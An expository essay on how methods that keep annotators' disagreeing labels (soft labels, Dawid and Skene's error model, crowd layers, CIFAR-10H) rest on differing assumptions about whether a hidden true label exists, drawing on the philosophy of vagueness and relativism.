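# What disagreement-preserving annotation methods assume about hidden facts

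## Labels, disagreement and what a hidden fact would be

Supervised machine learning builds software from examples that people have already labeled. To build a filter for abusive comments, for example, a company gathers thousands of comments, pays people to label each one "toxic" or "not toxic", and adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels. Each comment is an item, and each person who labels it is an annotator. Annotators often give the same item different labels. Most projects resolve these differences by vote, but a growing number of methods keep them. A researcher can keep every label and still believe that one of them was correct, so the choice of method does not settle what the disagreement was about.

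### From raw labels to a test score

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) splits the work into data, modelling and evaluation. At the data stage, several annotators label each item and researchers combine their answers into one label (aggregation), usually by majority vote and sometimes with a statistical model that gives reliable annotators more weight. The gold label is the result of this step, or a label supplied instead by experts or a discussion among the annotators. The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and training adjusts the model to raise the gold label's probability. Researchers then test the model on items held back from training. They measure how often its most probable label is the gold label (accuracy), or compute F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Both are forms of hard evaluation, which counts one label per item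 as right.

Suppose ten people label a comment and six of them choose "toxic". After a majority vote, the other four labels have no effect on training or on the score. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.51 gets the same test score as one that gives it 0.99. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators behind each label, and use it as a soft label of 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". Training then reduces a distance between the model's probabilities and those shares, as Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* A common choice is cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where p is the annotators' share for a label, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the labels. For this comment, an output of 0.6 for "toxic" gives a cross-entropy of 0.67, the lowest possible, and an output of 0.99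 gives 1.85. Using such a distance at test time is called soft evaluation.

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' differing labels. The weak form applies this only to data collection and analysis, and the strong form extends it to training and testing. The strong form has developed slowly. Plank (2022) noted that most papers with a new method for learning from disagreement still scored it against gold labels. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues made the same complaint in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). They argued that this happens because a model usually has to give one output, and the field has hardly any way to measure that output's quality except by comparing it with the gold label.

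Annotators disagree for different reasons on different items. Some labels are mistakes caused by inattention. Sometimes the annotator lacks context. For example, a comment may contain a slur that a community has reclaimed, and whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Khurana and colleagues call such items ambiguous and distinguish them from "polyphonic" ones, such as "I hate boomers", where the meaning is plain but people differ over whether boomers can be a target of hate speech at all. Annotators also disagree about uncontroversial subjects. Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which annotators split over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, although Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as a question with a safe single answer.

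For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in conversations, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. They initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question after they corrected errors and the researchers counted as agreement the cases where annotators accepted each other's answers as equally correct. The annotators called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. A raw disagreement rate therefore combines errors, equally correct answers and differences in interpretation. However, these classifications are the annotators' own judgments, and an annotator who accepts another reading as valid has not shown that the comment lacks a correct label.

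### Three accounts of a contested comment

Annotators may still disagree about whether a comment is toxic even when they all have the context and none has made a slip. One possibility is that there is a hidden fact, a correct answer that holds whatever the annotators say and that their labels may get wrong. Their variation is then noise, meaning error relative to that answer. This view is easy to accept for a blurred photograph of a cat, since the photographer knows what was in front of the camera. It is harder to defend for "toxic", because the word is vague in the philosophical sense of having borderline cases, as "heap" and "bald" do.

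The boldest defence is epistemicism, the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into a non-heap, though nobody can know which grain it is. On this view, statements about borderline cases are still true or false, and in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) he counts it as a great advantage that classical logic survives. He traces the ignorance to language use, because a word's boundary depends on how a community uses the word. As *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* presents his argument, a slight shift in use that nobody noticed would have moved the boundary. So a speaker who correctly calls a borderline comment toxic could easily have said the same words falsely, which makes the judgement too unreliable to count as knowledge. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains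 that for an epistemicist, disagreements that nothing can resolve reflect speakers' ignorance of a sharp line and are no sign that the line is missing.

Williamson's view supports the gold label less than it seems to. If he is right, the split vote is no evidence against there being a correct answer, but in a borderline case the expert adjudicator cannot know that answer either.

On another account, there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. This rule doesn't settle whether 14 is nice, and no research would help. This is indeterminacy, meaning that no further fact makes one of the competing labels correct. Fine's theory, supervaluationism, says that a vague sentence is true if it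 is true on every way of making the language completely precise. "14 is nice" is true on some ways and false on others, so it is neither true nor false, but "14 is nice or it is not" is true on all of them, so it is true.

On this theory, annotators can still be wrong about many comments. A comment that is toxic on every acceptable way of sharpening the word is toxic, and an annotator who labels it "not toxic" has made a mistake. This kind of mistake is impossible only on borderline comments, where neither "toxic" nor "not toxic" is correct. Fine adds that a linguistic decision can give such cases an answer. In a labelling project, that would mean adopting stricter guidelines.

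Fleisig and colleagues mention another way there can be no single truth, which is that reasonable people fully understand the task and have different opinions. A philosopher might say that each of them is right. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where A believes something, B believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this cannot happen. One of the two beliefs must be untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake, so either A or B is mistaken. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by redefining a mistake as believing what is not true from one's own perspective. "Sardines are tasty" can be true from A's perspective and false from B's.

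Error is possible on this view too. Kölbel imagines a man who ranks one film star as prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like, and who would change his mind on seeing a picture. *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane's summary of his 2014 book, develops a related relativism on which the truth of a claim depends on the context from which someone assesses it. Unlike milder views, it requires speakers whose perspective has changed to retract what they said earlier, even if they were entitled to say it then.

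A simpler theory is that "toxic" just means "toxic to me" or "toxic by my group's standards". Annotators who differ would then not contradict each other. Kölbel rejects the parallel theory of taste because it turns a judgement about a painting into a report about the speaker. The choice between the theories affects how to word the instructions ("is this toxic?" or "does this offend you?"), but it matters less for what a dataset contains, since on either theory each annotator or group has its own correct answer.

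### A variable in a formula and a fact in the world

Two of these accounts go easily into equations. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true label and ε_ijt is error. To let truth vary by person they replace μ_j with μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how that annotator interprets the item. In their illustration two people each judge "You're being ridiculous" twice. One marks it offensive both times, the other marks it inoffensive both times. With a single μ_j at least one of them is wrong, and with μ_ij neither is. Indeterminacy has no such place in the scheme. Ambiguity enters as a further term that makes the label harder to get right, which is not the same as there being no right label.

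μ is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the analyst infers from the labels. It is tempting to conclude that if the model fits the data well, μ exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), explain why that does not follow. They cite a demonstration by Wood from 1978: have people toss coins, treat the results as answers to test questions, and the data agree perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard model of ability in educational testing. Nobody infers a hidden talent for heads. The latent variable may be a mere "numerical trick" for summarising the data.

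Borsboom and colleagues, however, think that anyone who uses these models to estimate something must assume it exists, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is something to be right about. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, reports a reply by Hood (2013) that the practice requires only that hypotheses about unobservable things can in principle be justified, not a commitment to what exists. The reply seems right about computation, since anyone may fit the model as a way to compress votes. It is harder to defend once researchers describe the results in words. A researcher who reports an annotator's "error rate", rather than a "rate of departure from the consensus", implies that there was something to get wrong.

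### Six labels out of ten

Three different explanations fit the comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. The comment may be toxic, with each annotator independently getting it right with probability 0.6. Or 60% of people may hold a settled view that it is toxic and the other 40% a settled view that it is not, and the project drew ten people at random. Or everybody may waver, and would say "toxic" on 60% of occasions. In each case the chance of exactly six "toxic" labels is 210 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 25%, and every other count is also equally likely under all three explanations. With one label per person, this comment's labels alone can't show which explanation is right.

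The explanation based on accuracy is compatible with those based on settled or wavering views, because the first is about the comment and the others are about people. If 40% of annotators have a settled view that differs from the majority's, they may be missing a fact, there may be no fact, or each camp may be right from its own perspective. Annotators may waver because they can't tell where the line between harmful and harmless is, or because there is no line there. The comment could also be harmless, with each annotator wrong 60% of the time. Only the assumption that annotators do better than chance rules this out.

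Borsboom and colleagues describe the same split in psychological testing. If people at John's level of intelligence get an item right with probability 0.7, that may mean that John himself would succeed 70% of the time, or that 70% of people like John always succeed and the rest always fail. The expected proportion of correct answers is the same either way. Similarly, the entry *Vagueness* in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* models the vague word "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of about 181 cm then counts as tall 60% of the time, whether the threshold differs from person to person or changes within each person.

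Asking the same people again would help show whether a 60/40 split comes from settled disagreement or from wavering. If views are settled, everyone repeats their answer. If each person independently gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, their two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Memory undermines this test because people may repeat an answer just to be consistent, and Borsboom and colleagues remark that independent repetitions would require brainwashing people in between. Even a clean result would only describe how stable the annotators' answers are. It is harder to say whether any data could rule out a boundary that nobody can locate.

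The choice between the stories still has practical consequences. Suppose there is a hidden fact, toxic and harmless are equally likely beforehand, and every annotator is right with probability 0.6. Each surplus "toxic" vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Six votes against four give odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69 that the comment is toxic. Sixty against forty give odds of more than 3,000 to 1, or near certainty. If the aim is instead to learn what share of people find the comment toxic, the extra ninety annotators only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. A soft label of 0.6 is therefore a sensible estimate of that share, but a poor one of the probability that the comment is in fact toxic.

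### Target, error and perfect score

Authors do not always say which of these they have in mind, and what they say may not match what they compute. The answers to three questions show which one applies to a given method. Is the target, meaning the quantity the method estimates or predicts, a true label, a population share, or one person's answer? What counts as a labelling error? What would earn a perfect score?

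The definition of an annotation error can reverse a finding. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and two months later they reviewed the labels and the reasons behind them without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error compared with the rest. Part of that difference results from their method, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected as their own, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the rest.

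Under hard evaluation, a model gets a perfect score on the comment that six of ten annotators labelled toxic by answering "toxic", and the four dissenters count as wrong whatever value the authors place on dissent. Under soft evaluation, it must output 0.6. If the test is to predict each annotator's own label, giving the same answer for everyone gets at most six of the ten right. A model with enough information about the annotators could get all ten right if their views were settled, but if they were wavering, its expected score would be no more than six.

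## Dawid and Skene's model of one true answer seen through errors

The clearest mathematical statement of the hidden-fact assumption is in Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which starts from errors in patient records. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers to the same question, with no way to look up the "true" one. The model still estimates each doctor's error rates, using how the doctors agree and disagree across many patients.

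Whether a patient has ever had a heart attack is easy to accept as a hidden fact, because two doctors who record different answers can't both be right. It is less obvious that there is one correct grade for a patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic, because fitness depends partly on how much risk seems acceptable. Dawid and Skene's model assumes one true answer in both cases. They applied it to grades from 1 to 4 that five anaesthetists gave 45 patients after reading the same forms (data reprinted in Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004, *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*). One of the five graded every patient three times, some weeks apart, and gave only 32 of the 45 the same grade each time.

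### True classes, prevalence and error tables

The model assumes that every item has one true class, z, among the available labels. The prevalence π_k is the share of items whose true class is k. Each annotator a has a table of probabilities θ_a(k, l), the chance that this annotator gives label l to an item of true class k. With two labels, two numbers determine the table. In toxicity annotation, for example, they can be the probability that the annotator calls a toxic comment toxic and the probability that they call a harmless comment harmless. For a strict annotator, these might be 0.95 and 0.70.

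The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the truth. If a comment is in fact toxic, learning that one annotator missed it tells us nothing about whether the next one will. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. It makes it possible to multiply the annotators' probabilities together:

P(z = k | labels) ∝ π_k × ∏ θ_a(k, l_a)

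where l_a is the label that annotator a gave and the product runs over the annotators.

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on both classes, and they vote yes, no and no. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the model gives yes a probability of 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though the majority voted no. The best annotator's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and each opposing vote divides them by 1.5, so six of the weaker annotators would have to vote no before no became the more likely answer.

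How common a category is can also affect which answer is most probable. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three annotators choose a category that only 20% of items belong to, and the probability that they are right is 0.11. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that an annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the analyst can reverse the labels.

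In practice nobody knows the accuracies in advance. If the true labels were available, the analyst could count each annotator's errors, and if the error tables were available, the formula above would give the true labels. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Make a first guess at the truth, usually from the votes. A comment that six of ten annotators called toxic starts with a probability of 0.6.
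2. Estimate the prevalence and the error tables as if those probabilities were right (the M-step). The comment counts as 0.6 of a toxic comment and 0.4 of a harmless one, so an annotator who called it toxic gets 0.6 of a correct answer and 0.4 of a false alarm.
3. Put the new prevalence and error tables into the formula and recalculate the probability of each class for every item (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

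The procedure gives more weight to annotators who often agree with the estimated truth, which moves the estimate further towards their answers. It can also stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution. For one patient in the 1979 data, four of the seven grades were 3 and the other three were 4, but the fitted model gave grade 4 a probability of 1.00. Swartz and colleagues refitted the data with various mild prior assumptions about the anaesthetists' accuracy. Every version favoured grade 3, with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.98.

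The model needs the assumption that annotators do better than chance, however much data there is. If the analyst swaps "toxic" and "harmless" throughout the solution, turning every accuracy of 0.9 into 0.1, the solution fits the labels equally well. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build the assumption into their software as a weak initial expectation that annotators are right 60% of the time. They say that the software estimates the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but the equations don't include that condition.

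### What happens to a minority view

In a hypothetical project, ten annotators label 100 comments. They all agree that 40 are toxic and another 40 are harmless. The remaining 20 contain a slur that three annotators always find toxic and the other seven never do. Starting from the votes, EM settles on 40 toxic comments and 60 harmless ones. The seven annotators are estimated to make no errors, while the other three each have an estimated false-alarm rate of one third (20 of the 60 harmless comments). The estimated probability that the disputed comments are harmless is 1. If the project had instead recruited seven annotators who find the slur toxic and three who don't, EM would have labeled the same 20 comments toxic, also with probability 1, and attributed the errors to the annotators who called them harmless.

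An attentive analyst could notice that the model doesn't fit the data. Three people who each raise false alarms independently on a third of the 60 harmless comments should disagree among themselves on about 40 of them, but these three never disagree. This shows that they have something in common, which could be a moral view or a shared misreading of the guidelines. Analysts who use cultural consensus theory, a related approach from anthropology, make a check of this kind before they estimate any answers.

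A third hidden class for "disputed" comments would describe this dataset perfectly. General latent class models allow extra classes, but Pullin and colleagues explain that Dawid and Skene's model must have exactly as many classes as labels, because otherwise the tables could not be interpreted as measures of the annotators' ability. The hidden-fact assumption is therefore part of the model's structure, and the data cannot overturn it.

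In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) ran the model on two DICES datasets, in which many people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. The model gave one label a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. According to the fitted error tables, annotators recognised "truly unsafe" items 78% to 83% of the time but "truly safe" ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

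The experiment shows that the model discards the label distribution. With ten annotators per item in the denser dataset, the KL divergence (cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value) from the full crowd's vote shares was about 13 times as large for the model's probabilities as for the raw vote shares. But it can't show that the disagreement was legitimate. Kohli acknowledges that anyone who thinks the model recovers a truth should expect its answers to differ from the raw counts.

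The same doubt applies to *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which Skene co-authored. Ten anaesthetists judged 200 patients, and the researchers found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another. They also estimated each patient's "true" fitness by maximum likelihood and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. The 1979 model would treat pessimism as errors that lean in one direction, but the pessimist might think the others take too many risks.

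### Training on every label and still inferring one truth

Later methods can train on every annotator's label, without a vote, and still assume one true answer. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) used conflicting labels from several radiologists to train software to tell from a medical scan whether a suspicious region was cancerous. The paper calls such labels "subjective", but its model assumes that each region has a hidden true label and that each radiologist tosses a biased coin to decide whether to report that label or its opposite. The radiologist reports the truth with probability α (the radiologist's sensitivity) if the region is cancerous, and with probability β (the specificity) if it is benign.

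The main change from the 1979 model is that a classifier calculates a prior probability of cancer from each image's features, replacing the single prevalence used for all scans. The E-step combines this probability with the radiologists' labels. The M-step re-estimates each radiologist's error rates and retrains the classifier on the combined probabilities, which serve as soft labels. A soft label of 0.8 means that the region has an estimated 80% chance of being cancerous, regardless of what share of radiologists labeled it cancerous.

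*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks by adding a "crowd layer" after the network's normal output. The layer has a separate matrix for each annotator, which converts that output into a prediction of the annotator's label. If an annotator tends to mistake one class for another, their matrix can account for the habit, so the shared part of the network learns less from it. After training, the researchers remove the crowd layer and use only the shared output, which they describe as a "shared estimated ground truth". Every annotator's labels contribute to training, but the finished system gives one answer and can't predict who would disagree with it.

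A model can also assume one hidden true answer without assuming that annotators err independently. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the crowd layer doesn't need the independence assumption.

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, use the term "source-filter model" for the general view that there is one objective truth, which disagreement obscures. They argue that systematic disagreements cast doubt on that truth, and give examples from LabelMe, a collection of photographs for which Rodrigues and Pereira gathered crowd labels. One photograph has the gold label "street", but every annotator who labelled it chose "inside city". Under hard evaluation, a network's label for this photograph counts as correct only if it differs from theirs. A street in a city fits both labels, and Uma and colleagues regard the annotators' label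 as acceptable too.

Dawid and Skene's model is still used, and the annotators do not have to be human. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language models when each may have its own systematic bias.

### Error rates from agreement, and how to spend a budget

If a hidden truth exists and errors are independent, even a simple agreement score reveals how often annotators are wrong. Suppose every annotator is right with the same probability a on both of two labels. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is A = a² + (1 − a)². Solving for the accuracy gives

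a = ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

when a is above one half. Agreement of 82% implies an accuracy of 0.9, and agreement of 52% implies 0.6.

In *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues develop this idea for any number of classes. They assume that all annotators have the same symmetric error table, are right more than half the time, and err independently given the true class. They also assume that the analyst knows how common each class is. They then use Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each possible true class from an item's labels, and train a classifier on those probabilities.

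Inferring accuracy from agreement depends entirely on these assumptions. If a population has a settled 60/40 split on every comment, two people drawn from it at random also agree 52% of the time, and the formula gives each of them an error rate of 40%. Shared mistakes can instead make the formula overestimate accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who are always wrong on a two-label task agree perfectly.

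Bucarelli and colleagues also prove that the probability of the true label tends to 1 for every item as the number of annotators grows. Under these assumptions, any remaining uncertainty about an item comes from having too few annotators.

The noise assumption also affects how to spend a labelling budget. A project that can afford 3,000 labels for a test set could label 3,000 comments once, or label 1,000 comments three times and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per item is best for picking the more accurate of two classifiers, once the budget is large enough. If each label is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.648. If one classifier's true accuracy is five percentage points higher, the expected gap between their scores is 1 point with single labels and 1.48 points with majority labels. But having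 three times as many comments reduces the random variation in the scores by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which is more than the 1.48-fold gain from voting. That gain never exceeds 1.5 when annotators are right more than half the time. The theorem can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

Dorner and Hardt limit their result to projects that have agreed to treat the majority vote of the whole population of annotators as the correct label. A correct label can then exist by agreement, without any deeper fact about toxicity, but the argument still needs one right answer per item. A single label can't show whether a comment divides people 60/40 or hardly at all. Kohli trained models to match the label distribution for pairs of sentences. The match stopped improving much at about ten annotators per item, but learning which items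 people disagree about took 20 to 50 annotators.

### Where the fact plainly exists

The single-truth model is right for some tasks. Whether a suspicious region on a scan is cancerous doesn't depend on what radiologists think. A biopsy can usually settle the matter, but Raykar and colleagues explain that it is expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often rely on radiologists' labels instead. If four of ten radiologists miss a tumour, a classifier trained to reproduce the 60/40 split would learn their mistakes. It makes sense to give more weight to the radiologists who are usually right. Biopsy results from even some of the patients would also let developers check the estimated error rates without relying on agreement among radiologists.

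Even when a fact exists, adding annotators may not reveal it. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied dermatologists' diagnoses of skin conditions from images. They assume that each patient has a true condition, but separate uncertainty due to unreliable annotators from uncertainty that remains because the image contains too little information. More or better-trained dermatologists can reduce the first kind but generally not the second. A misleading image may mislead everyone who sees it, and a model that treats their errors as independent can then assign near-certainty to the wrong diagnosis. The anaesthetists in Dawid and Skene's 1979 study faced the same risk because they all read the same forms.

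Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that independence does not hold in general, because nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. In another footnote, they say that sometimes even a biopsy can't confirm whether a patient has cancer, and that a "subjective ground truth" is then the best anyone can get. Their equations still assign a true label to those cases.

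## Soft labels for blurry images: CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is a standard test for image-recognition software, made up of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, each of an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. At that size a cat can look a lot like a dog. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had about 50 people label each of the 10,000 images in the test set, kept all the answers, and trained neural networks to predict what share of people chose each label. They named the dataset CIFAR-10H.

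About 2,500 paid workers made the 511,400 judgements, each sorting 200 images. The researchers chose tiny images partly because people make too few errors on sharp ones for those errors to be informative. Every 20 images, they included an obvious one as a check, and they removed the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. Such a check only makes sense if there is a right answer. Uma and colleagues report that the remaining workers matched the gold label 95% of the time on average, and that the majority answer matched it for 99.2% of the images. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images.

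### Why the best prediction is the label distribution

The networks learned by reducing the cross-entropy between the workers' shares, P, and the network's probabilities, Q. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(P,Q) = −Σ P ln Q = KL(P‖Q) + H(P)

H(P) = −Σ P ln P is the entropy of the workers' answers, which measures how spread out they are. It depends only on the labels, so training can change only the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). Since ln x is never more than x − 1, each term P ln(Q/P) is at most Q − P, and these differences sum to at most zero. The divergence is therefore never negative and is zero only when Q equals P, so the best possible prediction is the label distribution itself.

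Suppose 40 of 50 people label an image "cat" and 10 label it "dog". The entropy of their answers is 0.50, which is the lowest cross-entropy a network can reach on this image. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 reaches it. A network that gives "cat" 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.93, of which 0.43 is divergence.

Training on soft labels is also equivalent to training on every label separately. The loss for a single label of "cat" is −ln Q(cat). The losses for all 50 labels add up to −40 ln Q(cat) − 10 ln Q(dog), which is 50 times the cross-entropy with the soft label, so both procedures push the network in the same direction. They can still differ somewhat in practice, for example because an image with more labels counts for more when each label is a separate training example.

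Peterson and colleagues tried a procedure similar to the second one. Each time an image came up, they trained the network on one label drawn at random from the workers' answers. For most of their eight networks, cross-entropy with human labels on new images was within 0.01 of the value from training on soft labels.

### What the human labels improved

In the first experiment, the researchers trained eight types of network from scratch on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with gold labels and once with the workers' shares. They then tested the networks on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy against the gold labels averaged 83.5% after training on gold labels and 84.5% after training on the workers' shares.

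The gain was larger on less familiar images. The hardest test set used photographs of related things, such as zebras for "horse" and ibexes and gazelles for "deer", and accuracy there rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy with the gold labels improved much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary photographs and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the hardest set. Networks trained on human labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. (An ibex is a wild goat, so "deer" is the correct answer for it only because the researchers decided so.)

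To test whether any softening of the labels would have worked as well, the researchers took networks already trained on 50,000 gold-labelled images and trained them further in several ways. One method was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Another gave every image in a category, such as cat, the same soft label, which was the average of people's answers for that category. For a network called PyramidNet, cross-entropy with human labels on new images, where lower is better, was 0.51 after further training on gold labels, 0.49 with mixup, 0.36 with the category averages and 0.28 with each image's own soft label. Information about individual images therefore helped the network predict people's answers, but it mattered less for recognising objects. On a separate set of 2,000 photographs, PyramidNet's cross-entropy with the gold labels was 0.32 with category averages and 0.35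 with image-level labels, though some other networks did slightly better with the image-level ones.

The paper's claim about robustness is based on tests with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. After a one-step attack, networks trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on gold labels in five cases out of eight. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%, PyramidNet fell from 22% to 19%, and the average rose from about 21% to about 25%. A stronger attack, which alters the image over several steps, reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on gold labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. Training on human labels also roughly halved cross-entropy after the one-step attack, but some of that may reflect less confident predictions overall, because a network that spreads its probabilities is penalized less when it is wrong.

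### A fact behind every photograph

Each photograph in CIFAR-10H shows an object from one of ten categories. Uma and colleagues point out that even when an image is so small or distorted that people disagree, the object has only one correct label. If 40 people answer "cat" and 10 answer "dog", at least 10 are wrong. The soft label records how hard the animal is to recognise, so it reflects uncertainty about a fact that exists.

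This fits the way Peterson and colleagues justify their loss. They want the network to learn the probability of each category given the image. For "cat", one can think of this as the share of cats among all the things that could have produced those pixels. They assume that people's answers estimate this probability, but that assumption could fail. If all 50 people thought the animal was 80% likely to be a cat and gave their best guess, all 50 would answer "cat", and the soft label for "cat" would be 1.

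However, the formula does not require a fact behind the labels, such as whether an image shows a cat. If 40 of 50 people call a comment toxic, the loss is calculated in the same way and the best output is again 0.8. The calculation is the same whether the comment is in fact toxic, there is no fact, or each person is right from their own perspective. Training on soft labels therefore does not commit someone to any of these views.

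Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) use the same loss in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* but draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that when annotators persistently disagree because of "genuine epistemic uncertainty", the label distribution "is the ground truth". One of their three datasets is a subset of CIFAR-10H. The argument has some force for politeness, another of their examples, but is hard to accept for a blurred photo of a cat. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and here the annotators don't know what the photo shows.

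The difference matters once a network can identify images more accurately than people. Suppose an image shows a cat, 40 of 50 people label it correctly, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. If the label distribution is the truth, the network is overconfident and its worse score of 0.93 is justified. But if the aim is to identify animals, soft evaluation penalises the network for outperforming the annotators.

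### Credence in a fact or share of a population

A soft label can be a credence, meaning a degree of belief that an answer is true, or the share of a population that gives that answer. The two can differ greatly. Three votes of yes, no and no give "yes" a share of 0.33, but Dawid and Skene's model can give it a credence of 0.8 if the person who voted yes is much more reliable than the others. Either number can be used as a target for cross-entropy training, but a network trained on the share will lean towards no, and one trained on the credence will lean towards yes.

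Uma and colleagues tried both vote shares and credences as training targets. For the credences, they used the output of Dawid and Skene's model and of MACE, which both assume one true label per item. MACE also estimates how likely each annotator is to be answering without paying attention. They then measured accuracy against gold labels.

The credences had a clear lead on only one of six tasks, deciding whether a phrase in a text refers to something new or already mentioned. Accuracy on that task was 92.8% with MACE's credences and 90.7% with vote shares. The annotators varied a lot in ability, and many had labelled enough phrases for the models to estimate their reliability.

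On CIFAR-10H, training on vote shares gave better results than training on Dawid and Skene's credences (66.5% against 65.2%), even though every image has a true label. A likely reason is that, with 50 votes, the Dawid and Skene model assigns nearly all its credence to one label for most images, so training on its credences is much like training on gold labels, which gave 65.6%. Vote shares also reflect resemblances, such as a cat looking a bit like a dog. This information can help the network recognise other animals, even if a vote share of 0.2 for "dog" is far too high as a credence that the cat is a dog.

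For three tasks, the best target was a softmax of the vote counts, which replaces each count n with eⁿ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting numbers are neither vote shares nor credences. When five votes are spread over four of twelve labels, the softmax gives every unchosen label a small probability, which is why Uma and colleagues recommend it for data with low agreement. When ten votes split 6–4 between two labels, it instead widens the gap, giving 0.88 and 0.12.

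### Six tasks, scored in two ways

The main experiment of Uma and colleagues compared gold-label training with methods that combine, filter, weight or learn directly from annotators' labels. It used six tasks that they describe as "objective": CIFAR-10H, the task about new and old information, labeling LabelMe photographs, tagging parts of speech in tweets, identifying causes in medical sentences, and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They left out tasks such as detecting offensive language, where they think any single label would be arbitrary.

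The table compares gold and soft labels on the five tasks that have gold labels for training. Higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy are better.

| Task | Accuracy, gold labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, gold labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 89.1% | 79.8% | 3.35 | 1.36 |
| Medical causes | 84.9% | 75.6% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Textual entailment | 61.4% | 60.9% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
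| LabelMe | 97.2% | 84.7% | 5.16 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10H | 65.6% | 66.5% | 2.61 | 1.11 |

Gold labels gave clearly higher accuracy on three tasks, and soft labels gave better cross-entropy on all five. A researcher could therefore reverse the conclusion for LabelMe by choosing a different measure. CIFAR-10H was the only task where soft labels did better on both. The highest accuracy there, 68.5%, came from training on the workers' labels one by one, weighted by how many people had chosen each. In theory this minimises the same loss as soft labels, so the two-point difference must come from the details of training.

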